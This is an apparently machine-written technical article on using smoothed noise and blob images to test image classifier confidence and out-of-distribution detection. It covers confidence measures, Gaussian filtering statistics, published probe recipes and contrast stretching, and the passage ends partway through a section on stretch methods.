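# Smoothed noise and blob images as tests of image classifier confidence

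## How classifiers are tested on images that show nothing

An image classifier is a computer program, today nearly always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, has ten classes, including dogs, cats, automobiles and ships. Along with a class, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, which people usually interpret as its confidence. Researchers test whether this interpretation is justified by giving the network images that show nothing, such as television static. Static doesn't show an object from any of the classes, so the number should be low.

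Many of these tests use blurred random pixels instead of plain static. Their makers either blur the pixels with a Gaussian filter and stretch the contrast of the result, or cut the blurred pixels into blobs.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input belongs to none of the classes the classifier learned to tell apart. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data. A probe is a set of artificial images, made by a fixed recipe, used to test how a classifier responds to inputs without content.

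### From scores to confidence

The last layer of a classifier puts out one score per class, and a score can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the $K$ scores $o_1, \dots, o_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{o_i}}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{o_c}}$$

Suppose a network classifies images as cat, dog or ship, and gives one image the scores 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 (author's calculation). The largest, 0.67, is the confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

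A softmax classifier's probabilities add up to 1 for any image, so a classifier with the classes cat, dog and ship divides the full amount among those three even if none of them fits. This is true even when every score is low. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as scores of 10, 9 and 8, because only the differences between scores matter. The best the classifier can do with an image that shows nothing is to spread its probability evenly over its $K$ classes. Its confidence is then $1/K$, or 0.1 with ten classes and 0.001 with a thousand.

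Classifiers rarely spread probability evenly across the classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed this to the exponential function, which turns small additions to the scores into large changes in the probabilities. Doubling scores of 2, 1 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.67 to 0.87. In a ten-class network where nine scores are equal, the tenth needs to be only 4.4 higher for the confidence to reach 0.9, and with a thousand classes a lead of 9.1 is enough (author's calculation).

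Some methods avoid the floor of $1/K$. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, rescaled confidence with the formula $(p - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, so that an even spread counts as 0 and the example's 0.67 becomes 0.50. This does not change the order of the images. They also tried an extra "reject" class, which made a weaker detector. DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, gave the network a second output, a number $c$ between 0 and 1 that is separate from the class probabilities and can therefore be low when they are not. During training, a lower $c$ mixed more of the correct answer into the network's prediction but also increased a penalty of $-\log c$. Plain softmax confidence nevertheless remains the standard baseline.

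### Measures for a whole set of images

A single noise image is weak evidence about a classifier, so a test needs hundreds or thousands of images and a way to summarize the results. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, reported the mean maximum confidence (MMC), which is the average confidence over a test set. MMC has an obvious target on noise images, which is 0.100 for ten classes and 0.010 for a hundred. But it doesn't show how confidence varies between images. An MMC of 0.55 on noise can mean that every image got 0.55, or that half of them got 1.0 and the other half 0.1. The difference matters if a system acts on predictions above 0.9, because it would act on none of the images in the first case and half of them in the second.

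The other two measures use real images for comparison and show how well confidence separates ID from OOD images. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. AUROC depends only on how the images rank by confidence, so it can be close to 1 even when confidence on noise is high. Hendrycks and Gimpel's classifier for handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 83% on uniform noise but still reached an AUROC of 0.99, because the real digits scored even higher.

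FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, is measured at a single threshold. The threshold is set to keep 95% of the positive class, and FPR95 is the share of the negative class that is wrongly kept as well. The definition doesn't specify which class is positive, and papers differ on this.

Two different measures are called FPR95, and lower is better for both. Hein and colleagues treat ID images as positive, as do Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) in *In or Out?*, which introduced NINCO, a set of hand-checked OOD photographs for testing ImageNet classifiers. Their FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images that the detector wrongly flags as OOD when it catches 95% of the OOD images.

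FPR95 can differ widely depending on whether ID or OOD images are treated as positive. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 photographs (ID) and 100 noise images (OOD). It assigns a confidence of 0.99 to 94 photographs, 0.20 to the other six, which are murky, and 0.50 to every noise image. If ID images are positive, the threshold must fall to 0.20 to accept at least 95 photographs. All the noise images are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 100%. If OOD images are positive, a threshold just above 0.50 flags all the noise images and only the six murky photographs, so FPR95 is 6%. The difference can also be reversed. If every photograph gets 0.80, 94 noise images get 0.10 and the other six get 0.99, FPR95 is 6% with ID images as positive and 100% with OOD images as positive. AUROC is 0.94 in all these cases (author's calculation).

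It is easy to make the same mistake with published figures. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) reports an FPR95 of 99.2% and an AUROC of 84.3% for one network on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, with softmax confidence as the score and Gaussian noise as the probe. For the same kind of test, Hendrycks and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 54.3%, which looks far better, and an AUROC of 64.7%, which is a good deal worse. The two FPR95 figures are not comparable, because Liang and colleagues count ID images as positive and Hendrycks and colleagues do not. The AUROC figures are comparable as far as the definition goes, because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves AUROC unchanged.

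### Where the noise tests came from

Much of the interest in meaningless images comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014). The researchers took networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, or on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and produced images that no human could recognise but that the networks assigned to a class with 99.99% confidence. In one example, a network labelled white static a lion. They searched for these images using evolutionary algorithms or gradient ascent, which changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the confidence, rather than drawing pixels at random. The result therefore shows that such images exist, but not how often a network would respond this way to static that nobody had tuned.

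Two years later, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their networks on random images of Gaussian and uniform noise, along with photographs of scenes and images of unfamiliar letters. The digit classifier's mean confidence on the Gaussian noise was 91%. Liang and colleagues then specified exactly how to generate both kinds of noise, with 10,000 images of each, and DeVries and Taylor used the same specifications.

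ODIN, the method Liang and colleagues tested, divides the scores by a large constant before the softmax and changes each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence. They chose the constant and the size of the change separately for each OOD set, including the noise sets, using 1,000 images held back from that set. ODIN's near-perfect results on noise therefore come from a detector they had tuned on the same noise. Hendrycks and colleagues instead chose their settings using uniform noise and tested on Gaussian noise, two-valued noise and blobs.

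### Recipes for raw pixel noise

In raw pixel noise, every pixel value is drawn independently of the others. A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, and networks commonly receive them on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods of making this noise differ in the distribution they use for the values. The author calculated the last two columns of the table.

| Noise | How to choose the values | Share at exactly 0 or 1 | Standard deviation |
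|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | anywhere from 0 to 1, all equally likely | 0% | 0.29 |
| Gaussian, Liang and colleagues | bell curve with mean 0.5 and variance 1, clipped to 0–1 | 62% | 0.43 |
| Gaussian, Bitterwolf and colleagues | bell curve with mean 0.5 and a standard deviation from 0.05 to 0.5, chosen per image, clipped to 0–1 | 0% to 32% | 0.05 to 0.36 |
| Rademacher | 0 or 1, by coin toss | 100% | 0.50 |
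| Permuted-pixel | the pixels of a photograph in random order | as in the photograph | as in the photograph |

Clipping distorts the Gaussian noise in the second row. With a variance of 1, much of the bell curve falls outside the range from 0 to 1, and clipping sets those values to exactly 0 or exactly 1. About 31% of the values land at each end. In nearly a quarter of the pixels, all three values are 0 or 1, which makes the pixel pure black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow. At the lowest noise levels that Bitterwolf and colleagues use, Gaussian noise is instead a faint grain on mid-grey. Two papers that report results on "Gaussian noise" may therefore have tested their networks on quite different images.

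Rademacher noise uses only the two extreme values of the input range. Hendrycks and colleagues set each value to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and used a counterpart called Bernoulli noise for networks with inputs from 0 to 1. Bitterwolf and colleagues call the version with 0 and 1 Rademacher noise. Every pixel in this version has one of the eight pure colours, and no other noise on this scale has a higher contrast.

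A permuted-pixel image is a real photograph with the positions of its pixels shuffled. Each pixel keeps its three colour values, so the image has the same colours in the same amounts but loses its layout. A shuffled photograph of a beach keeps the beach's average colour, whereas uniform noise averages out to mid-grey in every image. This makes the permuted-pixel image a useful control, because high confidence on it cannot come from colours that no photograph contains.

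Software libraries still provide these test images. pytorch-ood, a library for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, includes a set of Gaussian noise images in its `pytorch_ood.dataset.img.noise` module, and another library, detectors, generates Rademacher noise and blobs.

### Which response counts as correct

A noise image has no correct label, so accuracy can't measure how well a classifier handles it. Hendrycks and colleagues use calibration instead. When a calibrated classifier makes many predictions at 30% confidence, 30% of them are right. On noise every class is wrong, so confidence should be as close to zero as the softmax allows. Hein and colleagues call low confidence far from the training data a minimal requirement for any classifier. They also prove that radial basis function networks, which compute their scores from the distances between an input and the training examples, can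 meet it. These networks assign nearly equal probability to every class when the input is far enough from all the training examples.

Detection is a less demanding standard, because a detector works if noise scores lower than real images do, even when both score high. Bitterwolf and colleagues include noise among their 17 "unit tests", simple artificial probes that any good OOD detector should pass. They suggest counting a test as failed when the detector accepts more than 10% of its images at the threshold that keeps 95% of real ones. For a vision transformer, a common type of network, that they tested on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this threshold was a confidence of 38%. A noise image at 35% would count as correctly rejected, although its confidence is 350 times the even share of 0.001 (author's calculation). The same image would do badly by the standard of Hein and colleagues. A claim that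 a classifier "handles" noise could rest on either standard, so the first thing to check is which one was applied.

The same points apply to the blurred test images, which also start as random pixels. Smooth noise is made by blurring raw pixel noise with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, and then stretching the contrast linearly. It looks like soft coloured clouds. Blob images start with random values of either 0 or 1. Blurring these and setting everything below a threshold to zero leaves irregular patches with sharp edges.

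## Why random pixels are blurred, and what the filter does

You can usually guess the colour of a pixel in a photograph from the pixel next to it. Sky, fur and asphalt each cover many pixels, and their brightness changes little from one pixel to the next except at an edge. In raw pixel noise, each value is drawn separately, so neighbouring pixels don't help you predict it. A Gaussian filter gives neighbouring random pixels some of the similarity found in photographs, but the resulting image still doesn't depict anything.

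### How photographs differ from raw noise

The correlation between two pixels is 1 if they always rise and fall together and 0 if they vary independently. The power spectrum divides an image's variance among spatial frequencies, which count the cycles from light to dark and back per pixel or per image width. A broad gradient has a low frequency. Alternating light and dark columns, the finest pattern pixels can hold, have a frequency of half a cycle per pixel, or 16 cycles across a CIFAR-10 image. As Reinhard, Shirley and Troscianko (2001) explain in *Natural image statistics for computer graphics*, the spectrum and the correlations are Fourier transforms of each other, so you can calculate either from the other.

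*Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells* (Field, 1987) measured the spectra of six outdoor scenes from England and Greece, chosen to contain no buildings or roads. After a correction for the blur of the lens and film, power in all six fell roughly as $1/f^2$, where $f$ is the spatial frequency, so doubling the frequency cut the power to about a quarter. White noise, the general term for independent random values, has a flat spectrum by definition.

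Under the $1/f^2$ rule, every octave (a band that spans a doubling of frequency) has the same total power, so no scale dominates. For example, an image has room for four times as many separate patterns between 4 and 8 cycles per width as between 2 and 4, but each has a quarter of the power. Field points out that equal power per octave is what you would expect if contrast did not depend on viewing distance. Stepping back from a scene moves every pattern to a higher frequency, and only a $1/f^2$ spectrum looks the same afterwards. Ruderman (1994) confirmed this scaling. Shrinking a photograph is much like stepping back from it, so there is reason to expect the rule to hold for CIFAR-10 too. This is only an inference, however, and CIFAR-10 includes cars and ships, whereas Field photographed trees and rocks.

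The rate at which power falls with frequency varies a good deal between photographs. If power falls as $1/f^\alpha$, $\alpha$ averages 1.87 across just over 4,000 outdoor photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.43. Reinhard and colleagues obtained nearly the same values, 1.88 and 0.42, from 133 of these photographs. Each octave has about 1.5 times the power of the octave below it when $\alpha$ is 1.44, one standard deviation below the mean, and about 0.8 times when $\alpha$ is 2.30, one standard deviation above (author's calculation). Two sets of computer-rendered scenes, mostly indoors, had slopes of 1.92 and 1.97, so the rule does not depend on vegetation. Van der Schaaf (1998), in *Natural image statistics and visual processing*, found that total power and its fall-off vary considerably between images, and also with direction within one image. Field gives a field of grass and the night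 sky as examples of scenes that break the rule.

These slopes are weak evidence about the finest detail. Reinhard and colleagues analysed windows 512 pixels wide, which hold frequencies up to 256 cycles per width, but fitted the slope only to the lowest 127 because noise, aliasing and the limits of the lens can distort the higher ones. Raw pixel noise has about 80% of its power in the range they left out (author's calculation).

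Even so, the correlation between adjacent pixels easily distinguishes photographs from raw noise. In an image that follows $1/f^2$ exactly, this correlation is about 0.80 if the image is 256 pixels wide and 0.67 if it is 32 pixels wide. In raw noise it is 0. One colour channel of a 32-by-32 noise image has 992 pairs of horizontal neighbours, so the measured correlation is nearly always within 0.1 of zero (author's calculation). A detector could therefore reject raw noise by computing this correlation, without using any information about what dogs or ships look like.

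### The stated reason and the likely ones

Hein and colleagues' only stated reason for blurring their noise is "to have more low-frequency structure". They don't explain why they want that structure, so the further reasons below are inferences.

The most plausible reason for blurring the noise is that it removes an easy way to pass the test. A classifier might give raw noise low confidence only because raw noise has far more pixel-level detail than any photograph. It would pass, but the result wouldn't show how it handles other images without content, such as fog or an out-of-focus wall. Blurring removes the fine detail, so to pass, the classifier has to give low confidence to gentle variations of light and colour, which photographs also contain.

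The argument for blurring is stronger for training. Hein and colleagues wanted noise images mainly for a training method that pushes a network to spread its probability evenly across classes on them, and these images made up half of each training batch. If the images were raw noise, the network could learn to lower its confidence only on images with pixel-level detail. Blurring the noise makes that solution useless, but the network could still learn an equally narrow one for blurred images.

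Hein and colleagues also needed images that would practically never resemble a member of a training class, since the method would otherwise lower the network's confidence on real examples. They argue that uniform noise meets this condition and still does after smoothing. Photographs of unfamiliar things have more realistic structure than any noise, but somebody has to check them for objects from the training classes, which isn't necessary with smoothed noise.

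### What a Gaussian filter does to independent pixels

In the filter's weighted average, a pixel that lies $x$ columns and $y$ rows away has the weight

$$w(x,y) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the filter size in pixels. At $\sigma = 1$, the pixel itself gets a weight of 16%, each of its four direct neighbours gets 9.7% and each diagonal neighbour 5.9%. At $\sigma = 2.5$ the pixel itself gets only 2.5%, and the rest of the weight is spread over a much wider area (author's calculation).

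Let the original pixels be independent, each with variance $s^2$. The variance of a weighted sum of independent values is the sum of their variances times the squared weights. Replacing the sum over pixels with an integral, which is accurate once $\sigma$ is about 1 or more, gives

$$\text{variance after filtering} = s^2 \sum w^2 \approx \frac{s^2}{4\pi\sigma^2}$$

A plain average of $n$ independent values has variance $s^2/n$, so the filter reduces the variance as much as a plain average of $4\pi\sigma^2$ pixels would, or about 13 pixels at $\sigma = 1$ and 79 at $\sigma = 2.5$. More smoothing makes the image greyer, so recipes for smooth noise stretch the contrast afterwards.

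Two filtered pixels are correlated because their averages share some of the same original pixels. The closer together they are, the more they share. Multiplying the two sets of weights and adding up the products gives, for pixels a distance $d$ apart,

$$\text{correlation} = e^{-d^2/4\sigma^2}$$

Neither $s^2$ nor the distribution of the original values appears in this formula. The power spectrum follows from its Fourier transform. At a frequency of $f$ cycles per pixel, the filter multiplies the power by

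$$e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

The filter leaves broad gradients almost unchanged and removes nearly all fine detail. Raw noise has equal power at every frequency, so the filtered image's power spectrum has the same shape as the filter's power response. Linearly stretching the contrast of the whole image multiplies the power at every frequency above zero by the same constant, which leaves the spectrum's shape and the correlations between pixels unchanged.

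The correlations around a pixel add up to $4\pi\sigma^2$, which works as the area of one patch of cloud. Dividing the area of the image by it gives the number of independent patches. The average of the whole image varies as much as the average of that many independent values would. This number is not a count of visible clouds, because the image has no boundaries between patches.

The author calculated these quantities for one colour channel of a 32-by-32 image.

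| | Raw pixel noise | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left before the stretch | 100% | 8.0% | 1.3% |
| Standard deviation left | 100% | 28% | 11% |
| Correlation of adjacent pixels | 0 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Correlation of pixels 4 apart | 0 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Power left at 4 cycles per width | 100% | 54% | 2% |
| Power left at 16 cycles per width | 100% | 0.005% | practically none |
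| Independent patches | 1,024 | 81 | 13 |

A 32-by-32 image has 1,024 pixels per channel, but after blurring at $\sigma = 2.5$, each channel is only about as random as 13 independent numbers, or 39 for three independent channels. That is still far too much variety for two images to come out alike. But whole-image properties, such as the average colour or the difference in brightness between the left and right halves, vary a lot from one blurred image to the next, whereas they hardly vary in raw noise.

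The formulas apply to pixels far from the image's borders. Near a border, the filter extends past the image, and the software has to fill in the missing values. If it mirrors the image at its edges, it uses some original pixels twice, which raises the variance to about two times its interior value at an edge and four times in a corner (author's calculation). In a 32-pixel image filtered at $\sigma = 2.5$, about 70% of the pixels lie within three filter sizes of a border, so the figures in the last column are approximate.

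Blurring also makes different kinds of raw noise more alike, because it averages many independent pixel values, and such averages tend towards a bell curve whatever distribution the values come from. Uniform noise and Rademacher noise, which uses only 0 and 1, look quite different as raw pixels, but you could hardly tell them apart after filtering at $\sigma = 2.5$ and a contrast stretch. The distribution of pixel values matters a lot in raw noise, but much less than the filter size once the noise is smoothed.

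### One filter size gives one scale

A photograph of a street has detail of many sizes, from buildings and windows to bricks and their grain, whereas smooth noise has cloud-like patches of about one size. The next table, which the author calculated, shows how the variance of a 32-pixel image is spread across octaves of spatial frequency. The first of its four columns is an idealised photograph whose power follows $1/f^2$ exactly from 1 to 16 cycles per width.

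| Cycles per image width | $1/f^2$ image | Raw pixel noise | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 2.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | – | 0.3% | 4% | 21% |
| 1 to 2 | 25% | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 to 4 | 25% | 4% | 32% | 36% |
| 4 to 8 | 25% | 15% | 46% | 2% |
| 8 and above | 25% | 80% | 8% | practically none |

Power per octave in smooth noise peaks around a wavelength of $2\pi\sigma$ pixels, which is 6 pixels at $\sigma = 1$ and 16 at $\sigma = 2.5$. It declines on both sides of the peak, and extremely fast toward shorter wavelengths because the exponent contains $f^2$.

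Correlation shows the same thing, since a Gaussian filter can match a photograph's correlation at one distance but not at all distances. In a 256-pixel image with a $1/f^2$ spectrum, correlation falls from 0.80 for adjacent pixels to 0.36 for pixels ten apart. A Gaussian filter with a $\sigma$ of 1.06 also gives adjacent pixels a correlation of 0.80, but for pixels ten apart the correlation is less than one billionth (author's calculation).

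The filter stops a detector from rejecting noise images for having too much fine detail, but the detector could now reject them for having too little. At $\sigma = 2.5$, a smooth noise image contains no detail finer than four pixels. This new shortcut is less reliable than the old one, because a detector that rejected every smooth image would also reject some real photographs that are blurred or show a clear sky, whereas no ordinary photograph looks like raw noise.

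To make noise with a photograph's whole spectrum, you multiply the amplitude of each frequency in white noise by $1/f$ instead of using a Gaussian filter. Reinhard and colleagues describe a vision experiment that used similarly filtered noise. The experimenters gave partly mirror-symmetric noise different spectral slopes $\alpha$ and asked people whether they could see the symmetry. People did best when $\alpha$ was 2, the value typical of photographs.

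Even a perfect match to the spectrum of photographs would not ensure edges like theirs, because the spectrum carries no information about where things are. An edge is a place where patterns of many frequencies line up, and van der Schaaf notes that statistics of pixel pairs do not describe edges. Neither kind of filter can produce that alignment from independent pixels except by accident.

### A mixture of filter sizes

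A set of test images can cover more scales than any image in it. Suppose that each image gets its own $\sigma$, and that a contrast stretch then gives every image the same variance $V$. An image with filter size $\sigma$ has the spectrum

$$P_\sigma(f) = 4\pi\sigma^2 V\, e^{-4\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}$$

The factor $4\pi\sigma^2$ is the stretch making up for the lost variance. Now draw $\sigma$ log-uniformly between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, so that values from 10 to 20 are as likely as values from 20 to 40. Averaging the spectra over all the images gives (author's calculation)

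$$\bar P(f) = \frac{V}{2\pi \ln(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)} \cdot \frac{1}{f^2}\left(e^{-4\pi^2\sigma_1^2 f^2} - e^{-4\pi^2\sigma_2^2 f^2}\right)$$

At frequencies well inside the range from $1/(2\pi\sigma_2)$ to $1/(2\pi\sigma_1)$, the bracket is close to 1 and the average spectrum falls as $1/f^2$. This is because each filter size contributes one hump of power around its own frequency, and log-uniform sampling puts the same number of humps in every octave. Photographs are scale-invariant for the same reason.

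The result depends on the distribution and range of the filter sizes. If $\sigma$ is drawn uniformly instead of log-uniformly, large filters are more common and the average falls as $1/f^3$ over the same band. With sizes from 1.0 to 2.5, the bracket never exceeds 0.6, and there is no real $1/f^2$ band. Sizes from 10 to 85 come closer to $1/f^2$, with a bracket that rises to 0.93 and stays above one half for about three octaves (author's calculation).

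But the average spectrum describes the whole set, and a classifier receives one image at a time. One image in the set has a few huge clouds and another has many small ones, but none combines the two sizes the way a photograph combines coarse and fine detail. The mixture is still useful because, if a network's confidence is high only for clouds of a certain size, a test with a wide range of sizes is more likely to find the problem than a test with a single $\sigma$.

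### Recipes and their filter sizes

Hein and colleagues start half of their images as uniform noise and the other half as training images with their pixels permuted. They blur both with a $\sigma$ between 1.0 and 2.5 and rescale the result to the range from 0 to 1. They do not state the distribution of $\sigma$ within its range.

Shuffling a photograph's pixels flattens its spectrum, so the filter formulas also apply to permuted-pixel images, with the photograph's own variance as $s^2$. Once blurred, a shuffled photograph differs from uniform noise mainly in colour. Uniform noise has independent channels, so blurring it produces patches of all hues around mid-grey. Shuffling keeps each pixel's red, green and blue values together, and in most photographs these rise and fall together, so the blurred result is mostly lighter and darker shades of the photograph's average colour. Using both kinds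 of image tests the classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar colours.

Bitterwolf and colleagues use smooth noise and smoothed permuted-pixel images as separate unit tests for ImageNet classifiers. For smooth noise, they blur uniform noise with a $\sigma$ picked at random for each image from 10, 15, 25, 40, 60 and 85. They then stretch the contrast so that the lowest value in any channel becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Two further tests, "smooth noise+" and "smooth color", use the same six filter sizes with a different stretch. For smoothed permuted-pixel images, they shuffle the pixels of an ImageNet photograph and blur the result with a $\sigma$ of 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8. They list no contrast stretch for these images, so the largest filters leave little more than the photograph's average colour.

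Both lists rise by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.7 at each step, so they are close to log-uniform. The average spectrum of Bitterwolf and colleagues' smooth noise should therefore fall roughly as $1/f^2$ from about 1 to 7 cycles across a 500-pixel image. The mixture covers the lowest three of the roughly eight octaves of spatial frequency in a photograph of that width (author's calculation). The $1/f^2$ fall is only approximate because stretching every image to the same range does not give them exactly the same variance.

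The filter of 85 pixels is used on much larger images than the filter of 2.5, so the two differ less as a share of image width than they do in pixels. The sizes of the larger images match those of random ImageNet images, so $\sigma$ as a share of the width varies from file to file. The table assumes 500 by 375 pixels, a common size in ImageNet, and the author calculated its last two columns.

| Recipe | $\sigma$ in pixels | Image size | $\sigma$ as share of width | Independent patches per channel |
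|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues, both halves | 1.0 to 2.5 | 32 × 32 | 3% to 8% | 81 to 13 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues, smooth noise | 10 to 85 | 500 × 375 | 2% to 17% | 149 to 2 |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues, smoothed permuted pixels | 1 to 8 | 500 × 375 | 0.2% to 1.6% | 14,900 to 233 |

Relative to image width, the middle sizes for smooth noise (15, 25 and 40 pixels) cover about the same range as the sizes used by Hein and colleagues. The two largest sizes go well beyond that range. At $\sigma = 85$, an image has room for about two independent patches per channel and consists of one or two broad colour gradients. At every point in the image, the filter extends past at least one border, so the exact result depends on how the software fills in values beyond the border.

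The smoothed permuted-pixel images are at the other end of the smoothness range. A $\sigma$ of 1 makes broad clouds in a CIFAR-10 image but only a fine, slightly soft grain in an image 500 pixels wide. Relative to image width, even a $\sigma$ of 8 in the larger image is smaller than any $\sigma$ in the recipe of Hein and colleagues. The two tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore differ in smoothness as well as colour, so colour alone may not explain why a detector passes one and fails the other.

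Pooling several filter sizes in one test also hides which sizes cause a failure. Each test has 400 images, about 67 for each of the six sizes of smooth noise. A detector that wrongly accepted every image of one size and none of the others would have an error rate of 17%, the same as one that wrongly accepted a sixth of the images at every size (author's calculation). Both fail at the suggested limit of 10%, but only the first has a problem with a particular size.

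### What resizing does to the filter size

A network rarely receives an ImageNet file at its original size. A common procedure shrinks the image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops a central square 224 pixels wide. For a 500-by-375 image, the shrinking factor is 0.68, so filter sizes from 10 to 85 pixels become 6.8 to 58. Shrinking leaves $\sigma$ unchanged as a share of the image, but cropping increases its share of the width because the square covers only 328 of the original 500 columns. The filter sizes are then 3% to 26% of the width the network receives, and at the largest size barely more than one independent patch per channel is left (author's calculation).

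The networks in the NINCO tests take inputs of different sizes, including 224, 256 and 384 pixels. A network that takes the full height of the same image at 384 pixels receives it slightly enlarged, so a $\sigma$ of 10 becomes 10.2 instead of 6.8. The same test files can therefore give two networks clouds of different fineness. This probably matters little for the large filter sizes, but it can matter for smoothed permuted-pixel images, because a $\sigma$ of 1 shrinks to 0.68 and most of the remaining detail is close to the finest that the pixels can hold.

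Resizing affects raw noise most. Good software averages neighbouring pixels when it shrinks an image, which blurs it. At a factor of 0.68, each new pixel covers about two old ones, and a plain average over that area removes about a third of the noise's contrast (author's calculation). Software that skips pixels instead leaves the noise unblurred.

Enlarging raw noise by repeating pixels makes neighbouring pixels correlated. For example, enlarging 32-pixel noise sevenfold for a network with 224-pixel inputs turns each original pixel into a flat 7 by 7 square. Six out of seven neighbouring pairs are then identical, and the correlation between adjacent pixels is 0.86 (author's calculation). This is higher than in smooth noise at $\sigma = 1$, even though the enlarged noise has not been through a Gaussian filter.

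## Contrast rescaling and its effect on confidence

Blurring removes most of the contrast of raw noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of uniform noise falls from 0.289 to 0.081 at σ = 1, 0.033 at σ = 2.5 and 0.001 at σ = 85 (author's calculation). Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness per channel, so the standard deviation at σ = 85 is a quarter of one level, and the image would look plain grey.

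Without a contrast stretch, a test of smoothness would become a test of flat grey. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran one of their unit tests, a set of images in a single shade of grey, on a ConvNeXt, a recent type of convolutional network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The detector wrongly accepted none of the grey images when it used softmax confidence as the score, but all of them when it used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of each class. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) links such failures to the size of the features. Images with little variation, such as plain black ones, often produce small features, and small features get a low OOD score whether or not the image is OOD. On very smooth noise without a stretch, the softmax detector would probably pass easily and the Mahalanobis detector would probably fail, for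 reasons that have little to do with smoothness.

### How the stretch works

The software finds the lowest and highest values in the blurred image, subtracts the lowest from every value and divides by the difference:

$$y = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Rescaling multiplies the contrast by a gain of $1/(x_{\max} - x_{\min})$. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image smoothed with a filter of σ = 2.5 typically spans about 0.27, so the gain is about 3.7. The software must rescale the values before rounding them to 256 levels. At σ = 85 the whole image spans less than two levels, so rescaling after rounding would turn smooth variation into a few flat patches with hard edges (author's calculation).

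The gain depends only on the largest and smallest of the image's 3,072 values. These tend to be further apart when the image has more independent values. Ten independent values from a bell curve span 3.1 standard deviations on average, a hundred span 5.0, and a thousand span 6.5. An image with many small clouds effectively has more independent values than one with a few large clouds, so its range is wider relative to its standard deviation, and fitting that range between 0 and 1 leaves it with less contrast. In the table, the standard deviation after blurring follows from the filter size alone. The author estimated the last two columns from the expected number of peaks in smooth random images.

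| Uniform noise | Image size | Standard deviation after blurring | Gain | Standard deviation after the stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 32 × 32 | 0.289 | 1 | 0.29 |
| σ = 1 | 32 × 32 | 0.081 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| σ = 2.5 | 32 × 32 | 0.033 | 3.7 | 0.14 |
| σ = 10 | 500 × 375 | 0.008 | 14 | 0.12 |
| σ = 85 | 500 × 375 | 0.001 | 150 | 0.19 |

After the stretch, contrast still varies with filter size, rising by about half between σ = 10 and σ = 85. It also varies between images of the same filter size, because some contain a more extreme pixel than others.

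The estimates assume that the software mirrors the image at its borders. If it treated the area outside the image as black instead, every image at σ = 85 would fall in brightness from about 0.48 in the middle to 0.13 in the corners. This dark frame would be hundreds of times stronger than the remaining noise, so only the frame would be visible after the stretch (author's calculation).

In an average CIFAR-10 photograph, the pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.20. Pooling the pixels of all the photographs gives about 0.25, because some photographs are lighter than others. The smooth noise of Hein and colleagues has about two thirds of the contrast of a typical photograph and less than half that of raw uniform noise. Comparing a network's confidence on raw and smooth noise therefore involves a change in contrast as well as smoothness.

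Rescaling can affect the other half of their noise images, the blurred permuted-pixel images, differently. For example, a photograph might have average red, green and blue values of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, a dull blue-grey. Blurring its shuffled pixels at σ = 2.5 leaves a standard deviation of about 0.02 within each channel, so most of the image's range comes from the differences between channels. Stretching all three channels together changes the average colour to roughly 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a strong blue, and gives the clouds within each channel a standard deviation of only about 0.07 (author's calculation). The clouds would have more than twice that contrast if the photograph's average colour were neutral.

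### Three ways to stretch smooth noise

Plain "smooth noise", one of Bitterwolf and colleagues' three smooth tests, applies one stretch to all three channels together. This can fail when the noise is very smooth, producing an image close to a single strong colour. Each channel of the raw noise has a slightly different average, and a filter with mirrored borders preserves that average while flattening everything else. With a large enough filter, the differences between the three averages exceed the variation within any channel. The stretch then sends one channel to nearly 1 everywhere, another to nearly 0, and the third to somewhere in between.

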